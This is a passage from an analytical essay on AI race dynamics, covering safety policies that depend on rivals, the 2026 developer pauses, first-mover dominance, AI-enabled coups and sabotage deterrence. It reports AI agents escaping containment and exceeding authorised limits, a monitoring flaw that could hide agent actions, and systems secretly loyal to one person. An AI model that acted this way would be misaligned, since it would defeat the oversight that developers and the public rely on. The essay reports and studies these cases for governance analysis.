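Neither study shows what companies do. Pham and colleagues state that the game leaves out regulation, communication and harm to others. In the game, a setback also hurts only the winner, which can make second place attractive. Suppose the maximum risk is 90 percent and your rival is unsafe in every round. If you are safe in the first round and then copy your rival, you lose the race by half a step, but you can't suffer a setback and you earn 16.6 units on average. Matching your rival from the start would earn you only 6.8. An AI developer in second place has no such protection if the winner's system causes a catastrophe. The people in the experiment also played for a few pounds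 over about 20 minutes, with no investors, staff or customers to answer to.

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Some companies' written policies are more direct evidence, because they specify what a developer may do if its competitors are less careful. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company handles models that could cause severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Since April 2025, it has allowed OpenAI to lower its own safeguard requirements in an area where another developer has released a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards.

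To use the clause, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also stay more protective than the rival, "in order to avoid a race to the bottom on safety". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and quoted Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute.

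If two developers both kept to these conditions, they could not drive each other to keep lowering their safeguards, because each would have to stay more careful than the other. A third developer with weak safeguards could still lead both to lower theirs towards its level. OpenAI would also judge for itself whether it met the condition about overall risk, and it would have a commercial reason to find the extra risk small. The clause is good evidence that OpenAI expected competition to put pressure on its safeguards, but not that it has ever lowered them for this reason.

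The Decoder noted that OpenAI published *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) shortly after reports that it had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. The Financial Times had reported that month that some testers now had days for work that had previously taken months, and that people familiar with the process blamed pressure to release models quickly. That would fit the race models well. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* offers a more innocent explanation. Technical advances let OpenAI improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it was building automated tests that could keep up, alongside slower reviews by experts. Automation can shorten testing without making it worse, but that doesn't fully answer the testers who thought their own work had become less thorough.

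Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped a promise to pause. In the first version, from 2023, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. The third version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic also publishes safety goals and grades its own progress towards them, but says these are not hard commitments.

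In announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons:

- The danger levels turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high either. By the time a longer laboratory study was finished, more powerful models were available.
- Governments had acted slowly, and politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.
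- One company might not be able to meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting a model against the most capable state hackers was not currently possible.

Only some of this is about rivalry, since ambiguous tests and foreign hackers would trouble even a company with no competitors. But one executive cited competition directly, telling TIME that it made little sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Semafor reported. According to Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) four more times by July, and the latest of these versions still has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

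A policy that ties a company's caution to the size of its lead is close to what Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts when developers know each other's capabilities. This is probably the best evidence in the companies' own documents that rivalry affects safety. The change was less abrupt than it looked, though, because earlier versions of the policy had already let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a less careful rival reached the same capabilities.

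Rivals can also copy each other's precautions. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its first one, and that some companies later added filters against biological weapons like its own. It says it introduced these protections alone and at a reasonable cost. Competition therefore seems to have done little to prevent these fairly cheap precautions, but Anthropic withdrew its promise before it had to keep the expensive part.

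### The pauses of 2026

In 2026 several leading developers stopped work unilaterally, which shows that rivalry does not make restraint impossible. Most of these decisions followed incidents in which AI agents got past the restrictions meant to contain them or did things nobody had authorised, sometimes because of configuration errors.

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources towards safety. OpenAI later explained in a post, *Path to Astra*, that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

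OpenAI paused again in September, this time halting the training of its most capable models. On 23 October the company disclosed that it had resumed training on 1 October after tightening security and blocking internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

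Developers also delayed releases and paused evaluations. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. In October, OpenAI announced that it had resumed training and internal use of its frontier models, but did not say it had resumed work on that release. Anthropic said in an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted cybersecurity evaluations run by outsiders and paused some riskier training environments for several weeks. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. It is less clear exactly when Anthropic and Meta resumed normal operations.

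OpenAI seems to have used its September pause for safety work. Teams of its AI agents tried to break out of their restricted environments and found previously unknown flaws, which the company says it fixed before training resumed. The Straits Times also describes an outside review by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety. In a pilot earlier in the year, they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not checked the repairs.

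These decisions are evidence against the claim that competition leaves developers no choice, but much weaker evidence against the claim that it makes them less careful than they would otherwise be. OpenAI's two training pauses lasted less than four weeks in total, and it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, about two weeks after announcing the first pause. Without rivals, OpenAI might have paused for months, or it might have paused no longer than it did.

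The incidents also threatened the companies themselves. Businesses don't want to buy an agent that ignores its instructions, and a company whose agents attack other people's systems may face lawsuits and new laws. In the race models, the precautions most at risk are those that mainly benefit everyone else, and a developer that delays a faulty product to protect its customers and reputation may still neglect them. The delay of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of restraint than the training pauses because it postponed revenue as well as research, but it may also have protected OpenAI from an expensive failure.

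### Separating rivalry from other causes

Several people inside the companies blame the race. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September, wrote that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards self-improving AI, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. But a former Anthropic researcher told Murgia that "hubris" was an explanation, along with fear that "the next guy will do it even worse". Insiders know more than outsiders about what happened, but even they can't observe what their company would have done without competitors.

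Revenue is the hardest cause of short tests to separate from rivalry, because a company with no competitors also loses money when it delays a product. Suppose three more months of testing would postpone $2 billion in sales. A monopolist would make most of those sales three months later. A company with rivals might lose some customers for good, so the same tests would cost it more. If rivalry matters as well as revenue, tests should get shorter when a competitor is about to release something similar, even if expected sales are the same.

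Researchers could look for this pattern if companies disclosed when each round of testing began and ended. But competitors often release similar models at about the same time for reasons unrelated to fear. A new training method, for example, may let every developer improve its models faster and leave each less time to test. Surprise releases would be the most informative cases. If a company cut a scheduled six weeks of testing to two after a rival's unexpected launch, rivalry would be the likely cause.

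Developers may also test AI less because they think it is fairly safe, regardless of competition. There is some reason to doubt that this optimism is the main explanation. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that no developer had solved the problems of aligning and monitoring AI well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone in the next decade at more than 10 percent. Both companies continued to develop more powerful models. However, researchers don't necessarily make the final decision, and those who do may be more optimistic. The research on self-serving judgement would also suggest that a founder can fear AI in general while being too confident in her own company.

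Plain error doesn't require anyone to have chosen a higher risk. An engineer can misconfigure a system at a company with no rivals and plenty of time. Rivalry would be partly to blame if it left staff tired or hurried and they made more such mistakes, or if managers knew about a weakness and left it alone to meet a launch date. Internal messages could show whether anyone had asked for more time and what answer they got. The Musk lawsuit made public internal messages about who would control OpenAI, but outsiders have nothing as detailed about the testing of recent models.

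A company that cuts corners only because its competitors do should welcome rules that bind all of them. Axios reports that Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. If he is right, rivalry between American companies doesn't fully explain OpenAI's behavior, since the audits would have applied to its domestic competitors too. The company could have objected to how the proposals were written, or to having different rules in each state. It might also have worried about Chinese developers, whom a Massachusetts law would hardly restrain.

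Those developers make it harder to observe what happens when competition eases. If American companies tested more thoroughly after a rival stopped, that would suggest that fear of the rival had kept them from doing so earlier. But a pause of 11 days is too short to change most plans, and a pause by one American company leaves the others still competing with China. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said in September that the United States could not pause because "the Chinese won't pause". If developers or officials believe that, even a long pause by OpenAI might not make anyone else more careful.

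## Whether the first developer could dominate the others

Axios reported that Bessent said the United States could not pause, and that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters". That would be true only if leading in AI gave the leader power that those behind could not resist.

### How a small lead could become a large one

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known case that the first developer could dominate the others in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), part of an online reading guide to the book, gives his definition of a decisive strategic advantage as technological and other advantages "sufficient for complete world domination". Bostrom found that in past technological races, the leading project was usually a few months to a few years ahead of the next.

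A lead of that size might grow much larger because AI can do AI research. At first, people do nearly all the work of improving an AI. The AI itself starts to contribute most of the progress at a point Bostrom called the crossover, and each improvement then makes it better at finding the next. The first project to reach the crossover could speed up while its rivals continue at the old pace. *Superintelligence 6*, an earlier part of the reading guide, calls Bostrom's case for a fast takeoff one of the most controversial arguments in the book and finds it unconvincing.

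Suppose one developer is three months ahead of its only rival. If both work at normal speed, the lead stays at three months. Now suppose the leader automates its research and works ten times as fast. The rival still needs three months before it can do the same, and in that time the leader makes 30 months' worth of progress.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from the results of more than 50 tests, gives a rough idea of what that means. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, three months of progress is worth about 3.5 points, and 30 months about 35. A gain of 35 points is nearly the difference between GPT-4, released in March 2023, and Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026.

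Once the rival automates its research, it also works ten times as fast, and the gap stops growing. The rival is still only three months behind by the calendar. Whether the leader can dominate it depends on what the leader can do in those three months with an advantage that would normally take two and a half years to build. But if the leader's research keeps getting faster, the gap continues to widen.

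In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, argued by analogy with historical cases that the first developer could dominate the others even if AI changed the world gradually. Suppose a country 30 years ahead in industrial technology could have conquered its neighbours in the nineteenth century. If AI changes the world 10 times as fast as the Industrial Revolution did, a lead of three years would be enough, and at 100 times the speed, less than four months would be. The analogy fails if discoveries also leak to rivals 10 or 100 times as fast. Within months, Kokotajlo decided that one of his key arguments was flawed, and he offered an improved version in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*.

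### The objection that technology spreads

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, took the opposing view in a guest contribution to Katja Grace's guide. He argued that new technologies usually spread. A small group with a better method still does less research than the rest of the world combined, so larger groups overtake it. The small group also usually earns more by selling its technology than by hiding it. Christiano calculated that a team with a budget of $1 billion would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else, which he thought conceivable but unlikely.

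Developers have grown much larger since then. Anthropic must pay nearly $70 billion towards its computing commitments in the next twelve months. A company spending that much would need to become only about 140 times as productive to match Christiano's imaginary team. A reader of the guide objected that a developer would not have to outproduce the world if it could overpower the world's armies. Christiano replied that a team 1,000 times as productive would still be smaller than those armies.

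Military superiority doesn't always bring dominance either. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not take over the world. Readers of the guide disagreed about whether it could have. One thought that attacking Soviet cities early would have worked, while another pointed out that the Soviet Union had recently survived losing much of its territory and industry to Germany. KatjaGrace added that even if the country could have dominated the world, a small group of Americans could hardly have done so without the cooperation of pilots, engineers and officials.

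### Power without other people's consent

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI might remove the need for other people's cooperation in seizing and holding power. Davidson discusses the argument at length in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). Even a dictator depends on soldiers to use force and on civil servants to carry out decisions, and he can fall if enough of them refuse. In December 2024 the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Many of the soldiers carried out their orders half-heartedly, and within hours legislators got inside and voted to end martial law.

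If AI systems could do the work of those people, a leader would no longer have to persuade or frighten them. Davidson and his co-authors describe three dangers:

- An organisation's leaders could replace staff who might refuse an order with AI systems that are loyal to them personally.
- Someone could secretly train AI systems to serve him while they appear to serve everyone, and the systems could keep that loyalty after a government or army had adopted them.
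- A few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan and act faster than anyone trying to stop them.

OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 shows how much automating AI research could shift power inside a company. The board fired the chief executive, then reinstated him because nearly all the employees threatened to leave. If AI had been doing most of the research, the company could have survived without them, and whoever controlled the AI would have won the dispute. A reckless chief executive with such AI could also ignore employees who objected.

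A group trying to seize power this way would only need an advantage over the other institutions in its own country, so a foreign competitor one month behind would do little to stop it. The developer's leaders might try, but so might a head of state or a general, using AI that somebody else had built.

A coup that relied on AI would face practical limits. AI could probably replace analysts and administrators long before it could replace soldiers, because replacing soldiers would take robots, which are harder to build and hide than software. Courts, legislatures and opposition parties could also use AI. Davidson and his co-authors want developers to train their systems to refuse to help with a coup, and to give several institutions access to the best systems so that none has a monopoly. These safeguards would work only if people set them up while the officials and employees who could insist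 on them still had some bargaining power.

### How long leads have lasted

So far no developer has come close to dominating the others. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for 352 days, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models held the top position, for a median of about seven weeks. The longest of these leads, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed hands 17 times, but often one OpenAI model was replacing another. In Epoch's list of record-setting models, the lead passed from one company to another only nine times. Although individual models were quickly overtaken, OpenAI held the lead about 94 percent of the time between September 2024 and June 2026. Google led twice in that period, for 16 and 23 days. OpenAI was never far ahead, and some changes at the top are too small to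 be reliable. For example, Claude Fable 5 is slightly above OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro in one edition of the index and slightly below it in another.

The next table uses Epoch's scores to estimate how far behind the other developers were in the summer of 2026. For each model, it gives the most recent record-holder that the model outscored and the time between the two releases.

| Model | Released | Most recent record-holder it outscored | Delay |
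|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 16 July | GPT-5.3 Codex, February 2026 | 5 months |
| Qwen 3.8 Max (Alibaba) | 2 August | GPT-5.3 Codex, February 2026 | 6 months |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 8 July | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 8 months |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | 9 July | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | 31 July | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 8 months |

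The scores are uncertain by two or three points, so each delay could easily be two months longer or shorter. Still, two Chinese developers seem to have been closer to the frontier than Meta or xAI. This roughly agrees with Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

Models that anyone can download are not far behind either. Epoch AI found that the best of them trailed the frontier by about four months between January and May 2026, or six months under a stricter definition of catching up. The gap had averaged three months up to October 2025. The true gap may be larger, because downloadable models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private.

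### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

These short leads are evidence against dominance so far, but they occurred while people did most of the research. Bostrom's argument implies that leads will matter more once AI does most of it, so the better test is how close developers are to that point.

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. It rates its research work on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. In August 2026 Claude led 26 percent of the work, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. "Leading" means Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude either led or worked with people on more than 90 percent of the work, but it did not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured. Anthropic cautions that no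 standard method exists for such measurements and that using AI to judge AI's work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

Having AI lead 26 percent of research work could save much less than 26 percent of the time if people spend long hours checking the results. Even if that work took no time at all and everything else took as long as before, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. To make research ten times as fast, AI would have to eliminate 90 percent of the time it takes.

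The Epoch index shows no dramatic acceleration either. From December 2025 to June 2026 the best score rose by 7.4 points, or about 15 a year, which is close to the earlier trend. At double the earlier pace, it would have risen by about 14 points in those six months. However, Claude took over much of its share of the work only after February, and faster research takes time to reach released models.

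Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, modelled when such feedback could sustain itself. Better algorithms produce more capable AI, which produces more research, which finds better algorithms. The strength of this loop is the product of three responses:

- how much algorithms eventually improve when research effort rises by 1 percent
- how much research effort rises when AI becomes 1 percent more capable
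- how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve by 1 percent.

If the product is greater than 1, progress keeps accelerating even if the developer adds no people or computing power. If it is below 1, progress slows unless those inputs grow. Automating all research wouldn't guarantee acceleration, because good ideas may become harder to find more quickly than AI gets better at finding them.

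Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the loop would sustain itself if each extra point on the Epoch index made research at least 15 percent more productive. They put the gain since coding agents appeared at roughly 9 percent per point. That figure has been rising, but both estimates are very uncertain.

A feedback loop that can't sustain itself could still help a leader considerably. Nine percent is 60 percent of the required 15 percent. At that strength, an improvement of 1 percent leads to another 0.6 percent, then 0.36 percent, and so on, for an eventual total of 2.5 percent. At 90 percent of the required strength, the total would be 10 percent. In the model, feedback that strong could eventually make algorithmic progress ten times as fast if people and computing power kept growing at the same rate. But the full effect takes longer to build up as the loop gets stronger, and a rival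 might catch up first.

A shortage of computing power could also weaken the loop. Researchers have to test new ideas on computers, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024. An AI that had ten times as many ideas would need far more chips to test them, unless it was also much better at choosing which ones to test. Some improvements also have a natural limit. If a program already uses a chip at half its maximum efficiency, research can at most double the program's speed on that chip.

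AI may also become much better at improving algorithms without becoming much better at anything else. Companies can measure quickly whether an algorithm runs faster, but it takes longer to find out whether a medicine works or a military plan is sound. A developer could therefore pull far ahead in AI research and still have little power over other countries.

### What could hold a leader back

A rival that can't match the leader's research might steal the results. In the earlier example, the leader makes ten months' worth of progress every month. If the rival stole the leader's latest model once a month and had enough chips to run it, it would never be much more than ten months' worth of progress behind. This is plausible because RAND found that developers can't yet protect their models against the most capable state hackers. People also take ideas with them when they change jobs, but automation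 would reduce such leaks because fewer people would need to know how the best systems worked.

A stolen model is of little use to a country without enough chips to run many copies of it, and a leader can't quickly buy a much larger share of the world's chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total supply of AI chips grows 3.3-fold each year. A developer whose supply grew at that rate would gain about 35 percent more computing power during a three-month lead. A leader's suppliers may also be its competitors, as Google is for Anthropic, and could refuse to sell it more computing power. A leader with better AI would earn more money to spend on chips, but new factories take years to build.

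Governments are probably the strongest check on a company. Bostrom expected powerful states to want to monitor or take over a project if they foresaw where it was heading. Christiano thought that if a company came to dominate the economy, the state was more likely to seize its property than the company was to conquer anyone. But officials would have to notice in time, and a takeover would only move the advantage from the company to the government, whose leaders could then use it against their own citizens. Another country might also attack the project before it succeeded.

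Noticing in time could be difficult because the public sees only released models. Axios reported that in September 2026, a few days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI revealed that a more powerful, unreleased model had produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. The Epoch index can't show how far ahead such a model is. It could show a close race even while one developer was privately extending its lead, although rivals may have unreleased models too.

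A developer that hides its best model gives up the revenue from selling it. Anthropic's computing bills would stop it from doing this for long unless the hidden model made money some other way. KatjaGrace doubted that a successful project would struggle to choose between selling and hiding, because one option would probably be obviously better at the time. If hiding became the obvious choice, outsiders would have to rely on what companies report about their own research. Anthropic has suggested that other developers publish figures like its own.

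## How rivalry could turn into conflict

A company or country that expects a rival to pull ahead can act without waiting to see how the rival uses its lead. A company can sue or ask its government for help, and a government can cut off the rival's chips, sabotage its research or go to war. These steps are roughly in order of severity, though one need not lead to the next.

| Step | Has it happened by December 2026? |
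|---|---|
| Developers sue each other | Yes |
| Developers accuse rivals of copying their models | Yes |
| Developers ask governments to restrict rivals | Yes |
| A government limits a rival country's access to chips | Yes, the United States since 2022 |
| A government punishes a developer for limiting military use | Yes, in February 2026 |
| An AI agent breaks into another country's government systems | Yes, according to Australia |
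| A state sabotages a rival's AI project | No publicly known case |
| States go to war over AI | No |

Iranian drones damaged Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, but Iran was fighting a wider war, not trying to stop an AI project.

### Lawsuits, copying and appeals to governments

xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, claiming that former employees had taken confidential information, including source code for Grok, to new jobs there. Judge Rita Lin dismissed one version of the case in February 2026 and another on 15 June, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). She found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced one of its engineers, Xuechen Li, to misuse trade secrets, or that Li revealed any in a presentation he gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. Her decision bars xAI from filing the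 case again, though not from appealing. It doesn't establish that nobody took anything, only that xAI failed to connect OpenAI to a theft.

Accusations of copying mostly concern distillation, in which a developer trains a model on answers from another developer's model. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI complained about DeepSeek to a congressional committee the same month. Outsiders can't easily check these claims, and Anthropic and OpenAI would both benefit from restrictions on Chinese competitors. Anthropic presented its findings as a further reason to limit China's access to chips, which made a commercial complaint part of an argument about national security.

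A dispute between AI companies becomes more dangerous once the governments of the United States and China treat it as their own. A company will normally obey a court that orders it to pay damages, but no court has that kind of power over the two governments.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The American government has also clashed with an American developer. In 2025 Anthropic signed a contract with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million, and the armed forces began using Claude on classified networks. The Pentagon later demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. It argued that current AI was not reliable enough for such weapons.

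Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to agree. He threatened to use a law that lets the government direct private production for national defence. He also threatened to declare the company a risk to the military's supply chain, a label the government had previously kept for companies linked to foreign adversaries. Amodei pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, because one treated Claude as essential and the other as dangerous. About an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the supply chain label after the deadline had passed.

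OpenAI announced its own agreement that night. Altman said it ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force. But the contract also allowed all lawful uses, and critics doubted that its safeguards added much to existing law. He soon admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI tightened the wording on surveillance. In April, Google made an agreement for classified work that reportedly also covered any lawful purpose.

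Anthropic sued. In March Judge Lin, who was also hearing the xAI case, temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate supply chain designation while it considered the case.

The dispute matters abroad because it showed that American officials would not let a developer decide how they used its models. Even if an American company sincerely promised that nobody would ever use its AI against China, Chinese officials could not rely on that promise, because the US government might override the company or buy from a competitor. They have some reason, then, to treat an American company's lead in AI as a military lead for the United States.

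### Why a shift in power can cause an attack

War destroys things that both sides want, so two states that agree on who would probably win should usually prefer a deal. James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that one reason they sometimes fight anyway is that they may be unable to commit to keeping a deal. Robert Powell developed this idea in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), arguing that large, rapid shifts in power can make such commitments impossible.

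Suppose two states disagree over how to divide a prize worth 1. Each has a 50 percent chance of winning a war, and each would suffer losses worth 0.1 by fighting. War is then worth 0.5 − 0.1, or 0.4, to each state. Any division that gives each state more than 0.4, such as an equal split, is better for both than war.

Now suppose one state is about to build AI that will cut the other's chance of winning a war to 20 percent. Once it has the AI, the first state can expect 0.8 − 0.1, or 0.7, from a war, so it will concede at most 0.3. The other state can expect 0.4 from attacking now, so it does better to attack before the AI is built.

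Both states would do better than in a war today if the rising one permanently conceded 0.45. The rising state would keep 0.55, compared with the 0.4 it would get from war. But once it had the AI, it could get 0.7 by fighting, so it would gain by breaking a promise to concede. The other state knows this and attacks, even if the rising state intends to keep its promise.

In this example, no promise can prevent war if the weaker state's chance of winning will fall by more than both sides' combined losses from fighting, measured as a share of the prize. The chance falls by 30 percentage points, and the combined losses are 20 percent of the prize. If the AI reduced the chance only to 35 percent, the rising state could still concede up to 45 percent of the prize, and peace would be possible.

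Doubt about the technology also makes an attack less attractive. Suppose the AI project has a 50 percent chance of failing, and failure would leave the states with their equal split. For the weaker state, waiting is then worth at most 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.4, the same as attacking. Attacking would be clearly better only if the weaker state thought the project was more likely than not to succeed.

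Nuclear weapons make war far more destructive than in the example. If each state's losses from war equaled 40 percent of the prize, attacking now would be worth only 0.1, and the rising state could later concede up to 0.6 of the prize. But it might concede much less, because by then the weaker state would have little to threaten it with. A more reliable solution is for the rising state to bind itself now by handing over something it can't take back, sharing the AI, or stopping the project in a way its rival can verify.

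States have often passed up chances to attack a rising rival. In the early 1960s, for example, American officials considered attacking China's nuclear facilities and decided against it, though Israel did bomb an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. The commitment problem explains why an attack can be rational, but it doesn't show how often attacks will happen. It applies to AI only if a lead brings a large military advantage, and people disagree about whether it would.

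### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes using a smaller attack as a threat. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argued that if a state made an aggressive bid to dominate the world with AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. If every state expected this, none would gain by making such a bid. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

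Sabotage could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil a model's training. If these failed, a state could openly attack a data centre's power supply, and finally bomb the building. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought the great powers were already in roughly this position, because data centres are large and hard to defend. To make the situation more stable, they wanted states to say in advance what would provoke them, build data centres away from cities and consider inspections.

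In the earlier example, suppose the weaker state could stop the AI project through sabotage while losing only 2 percent of the prize. It would keep its half and end up with 0.48, more than the 0.4 it would get from war. Even with a one in four chance that the sabotage led to that same war, it could expect about 0.46. The rising state would then have little reason to start the project. But a nuclear war would do far more damage than the war in the example, so even a small chance of one could make sabotage not worth the risk.

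Critics have asked how a state would know when to act. Satellites can photograph a data centre, but they can't show what researchers have achieved inside it. A state could miss a breakthrough and act too late, or start a conflict over a breakthrough that never happened. In a 2025 reply, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja argued that deterrence doesn't require perfect knowledge, because a large project employs many people and uses a lot of equipment that foreign intelligence services can watch. This argument is weaker if better algorithms can produce a sudden advance on computers that a developer already has.

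It is also unclear what should count as crossing the line. Hendrycks and his co-authors were most worried about AI that improves itself with little human involvement, but developers are approaching that point gradually. Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's research work in August 2026, and there is no obvious reason why 40 or 60 percent would justify an attack if 26 percent does not. Hendrycks and his co-authors respond that governments can make red lines clearer by discussing them, and that deterrence has worked before without exact ones. The Cold War partly supports this, though an army crossing a border is much easier to see than a laboratory being automated.

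The most serious danger is probably escalation. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of punishment after an attack, whereas a state would have to sabotage an AI project before it had harmed anyone. The target might see this as an unprovoked act of war and retaliate. Sabotage might also delay the project by only a few months, after which the attacker would have to decide whether to repeat it. Hendrycks and his co-authors reply that states could start with limited, covert measures, and that allowing a rival to build superintelligence unopposed would also be dangerous.

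Wang, who has since become Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in an essay of 22 November 2026 that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than people (quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). If nobody can control such a system, a state has reason to sabotage even a friendly country's project, because the danger does not depend on who builds it.

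### A race towards expected ruin

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, used a simple model to argue that even fear of catastrophe may not stop a race. Two states can each deploy AGI or wait. Whoever deploys first pays the cost and takes the whole prize if the AGI is safe. If it is unsafe, the disaster hurts both states equally. Waiting allows more time for research, and after τ years the chance that the AGI is safe is 1 − e^(−λτ), where λ measures how quickly researchers learn. With λ at 0.8, that chance reaches about 80 percent after two years.

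Suppose the states have reached that point. In this invented example, safe AGI is worth 100, deploying it costs 10, and there is a 20% chance of a disaster in which each state would lose 500. A state that deploys first can expect 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 500 − 10 = −30. If it waits and its rival deploys, it can expect −0.2 × 500 = −100. So it deploys, even though it would have been better off if neither state had built AGI.

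If the loss from the disaster were 1,000 instead, the state would expect −130 from deploying first and −200 from coming second. The difference is still 70. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. Both states suffer the disaster whoever causes it, so its size doesn't affect the choice between first and second place.

In this example, deploying first is better than coming second whenever AGI is worth more than 12.5, but it brings an expected gain only if AGI is worth more than 137.5. Tan calls the range between these values the suicide region. A worse disaster widens the region because it raises the upper limit but not the lower one.

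Sincere concern about safety can make the rivalry worse. If a state trusts its own AGI more than its rival's, then the more it fears catastrophe, the more reason it has to hurry. Suppose it thinks its own AGI has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 percent. Deploying first then also appears to reduce the risk of disaster by 10 percentage points. This adds 50 to the advantage of being first if the state counts a disaster as a loss of 500, and 100 if it counts it as a loss of 1,000.

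All this assumes that if one state waits, the other will deploy. If both wait, each gets 0, which is better than the −30 from deploying alone. In the original example, a state that thinks its rival has less than a 30 percent chance of deploying does better by waiting. If the disaster would mean a loss of 1,000, waiting is better as long as that chance is below 65 percent. The prospect of a larger disaster can therefore deter both states, as long as neither is sure that the other will deploy.

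Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reached a similar conclusion with a model in which the country that comes second still benefits from AGI. In their model, cooperation becomes more stable when the perceived drawbacks of hurrying outweigh the advantage of being first. Tan answers that their model describes a choice made before a race begins, while his describes a race already under way. But a race that has begun can still stop if each side has good evidence that the other is stopping, and in other models states can choose a moratorium.

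Tan's model also depends heavily on the assumption that the winner takes everything. The next table keeps the original numbers but gives the second-place state a share of the benefits of safe AGI.

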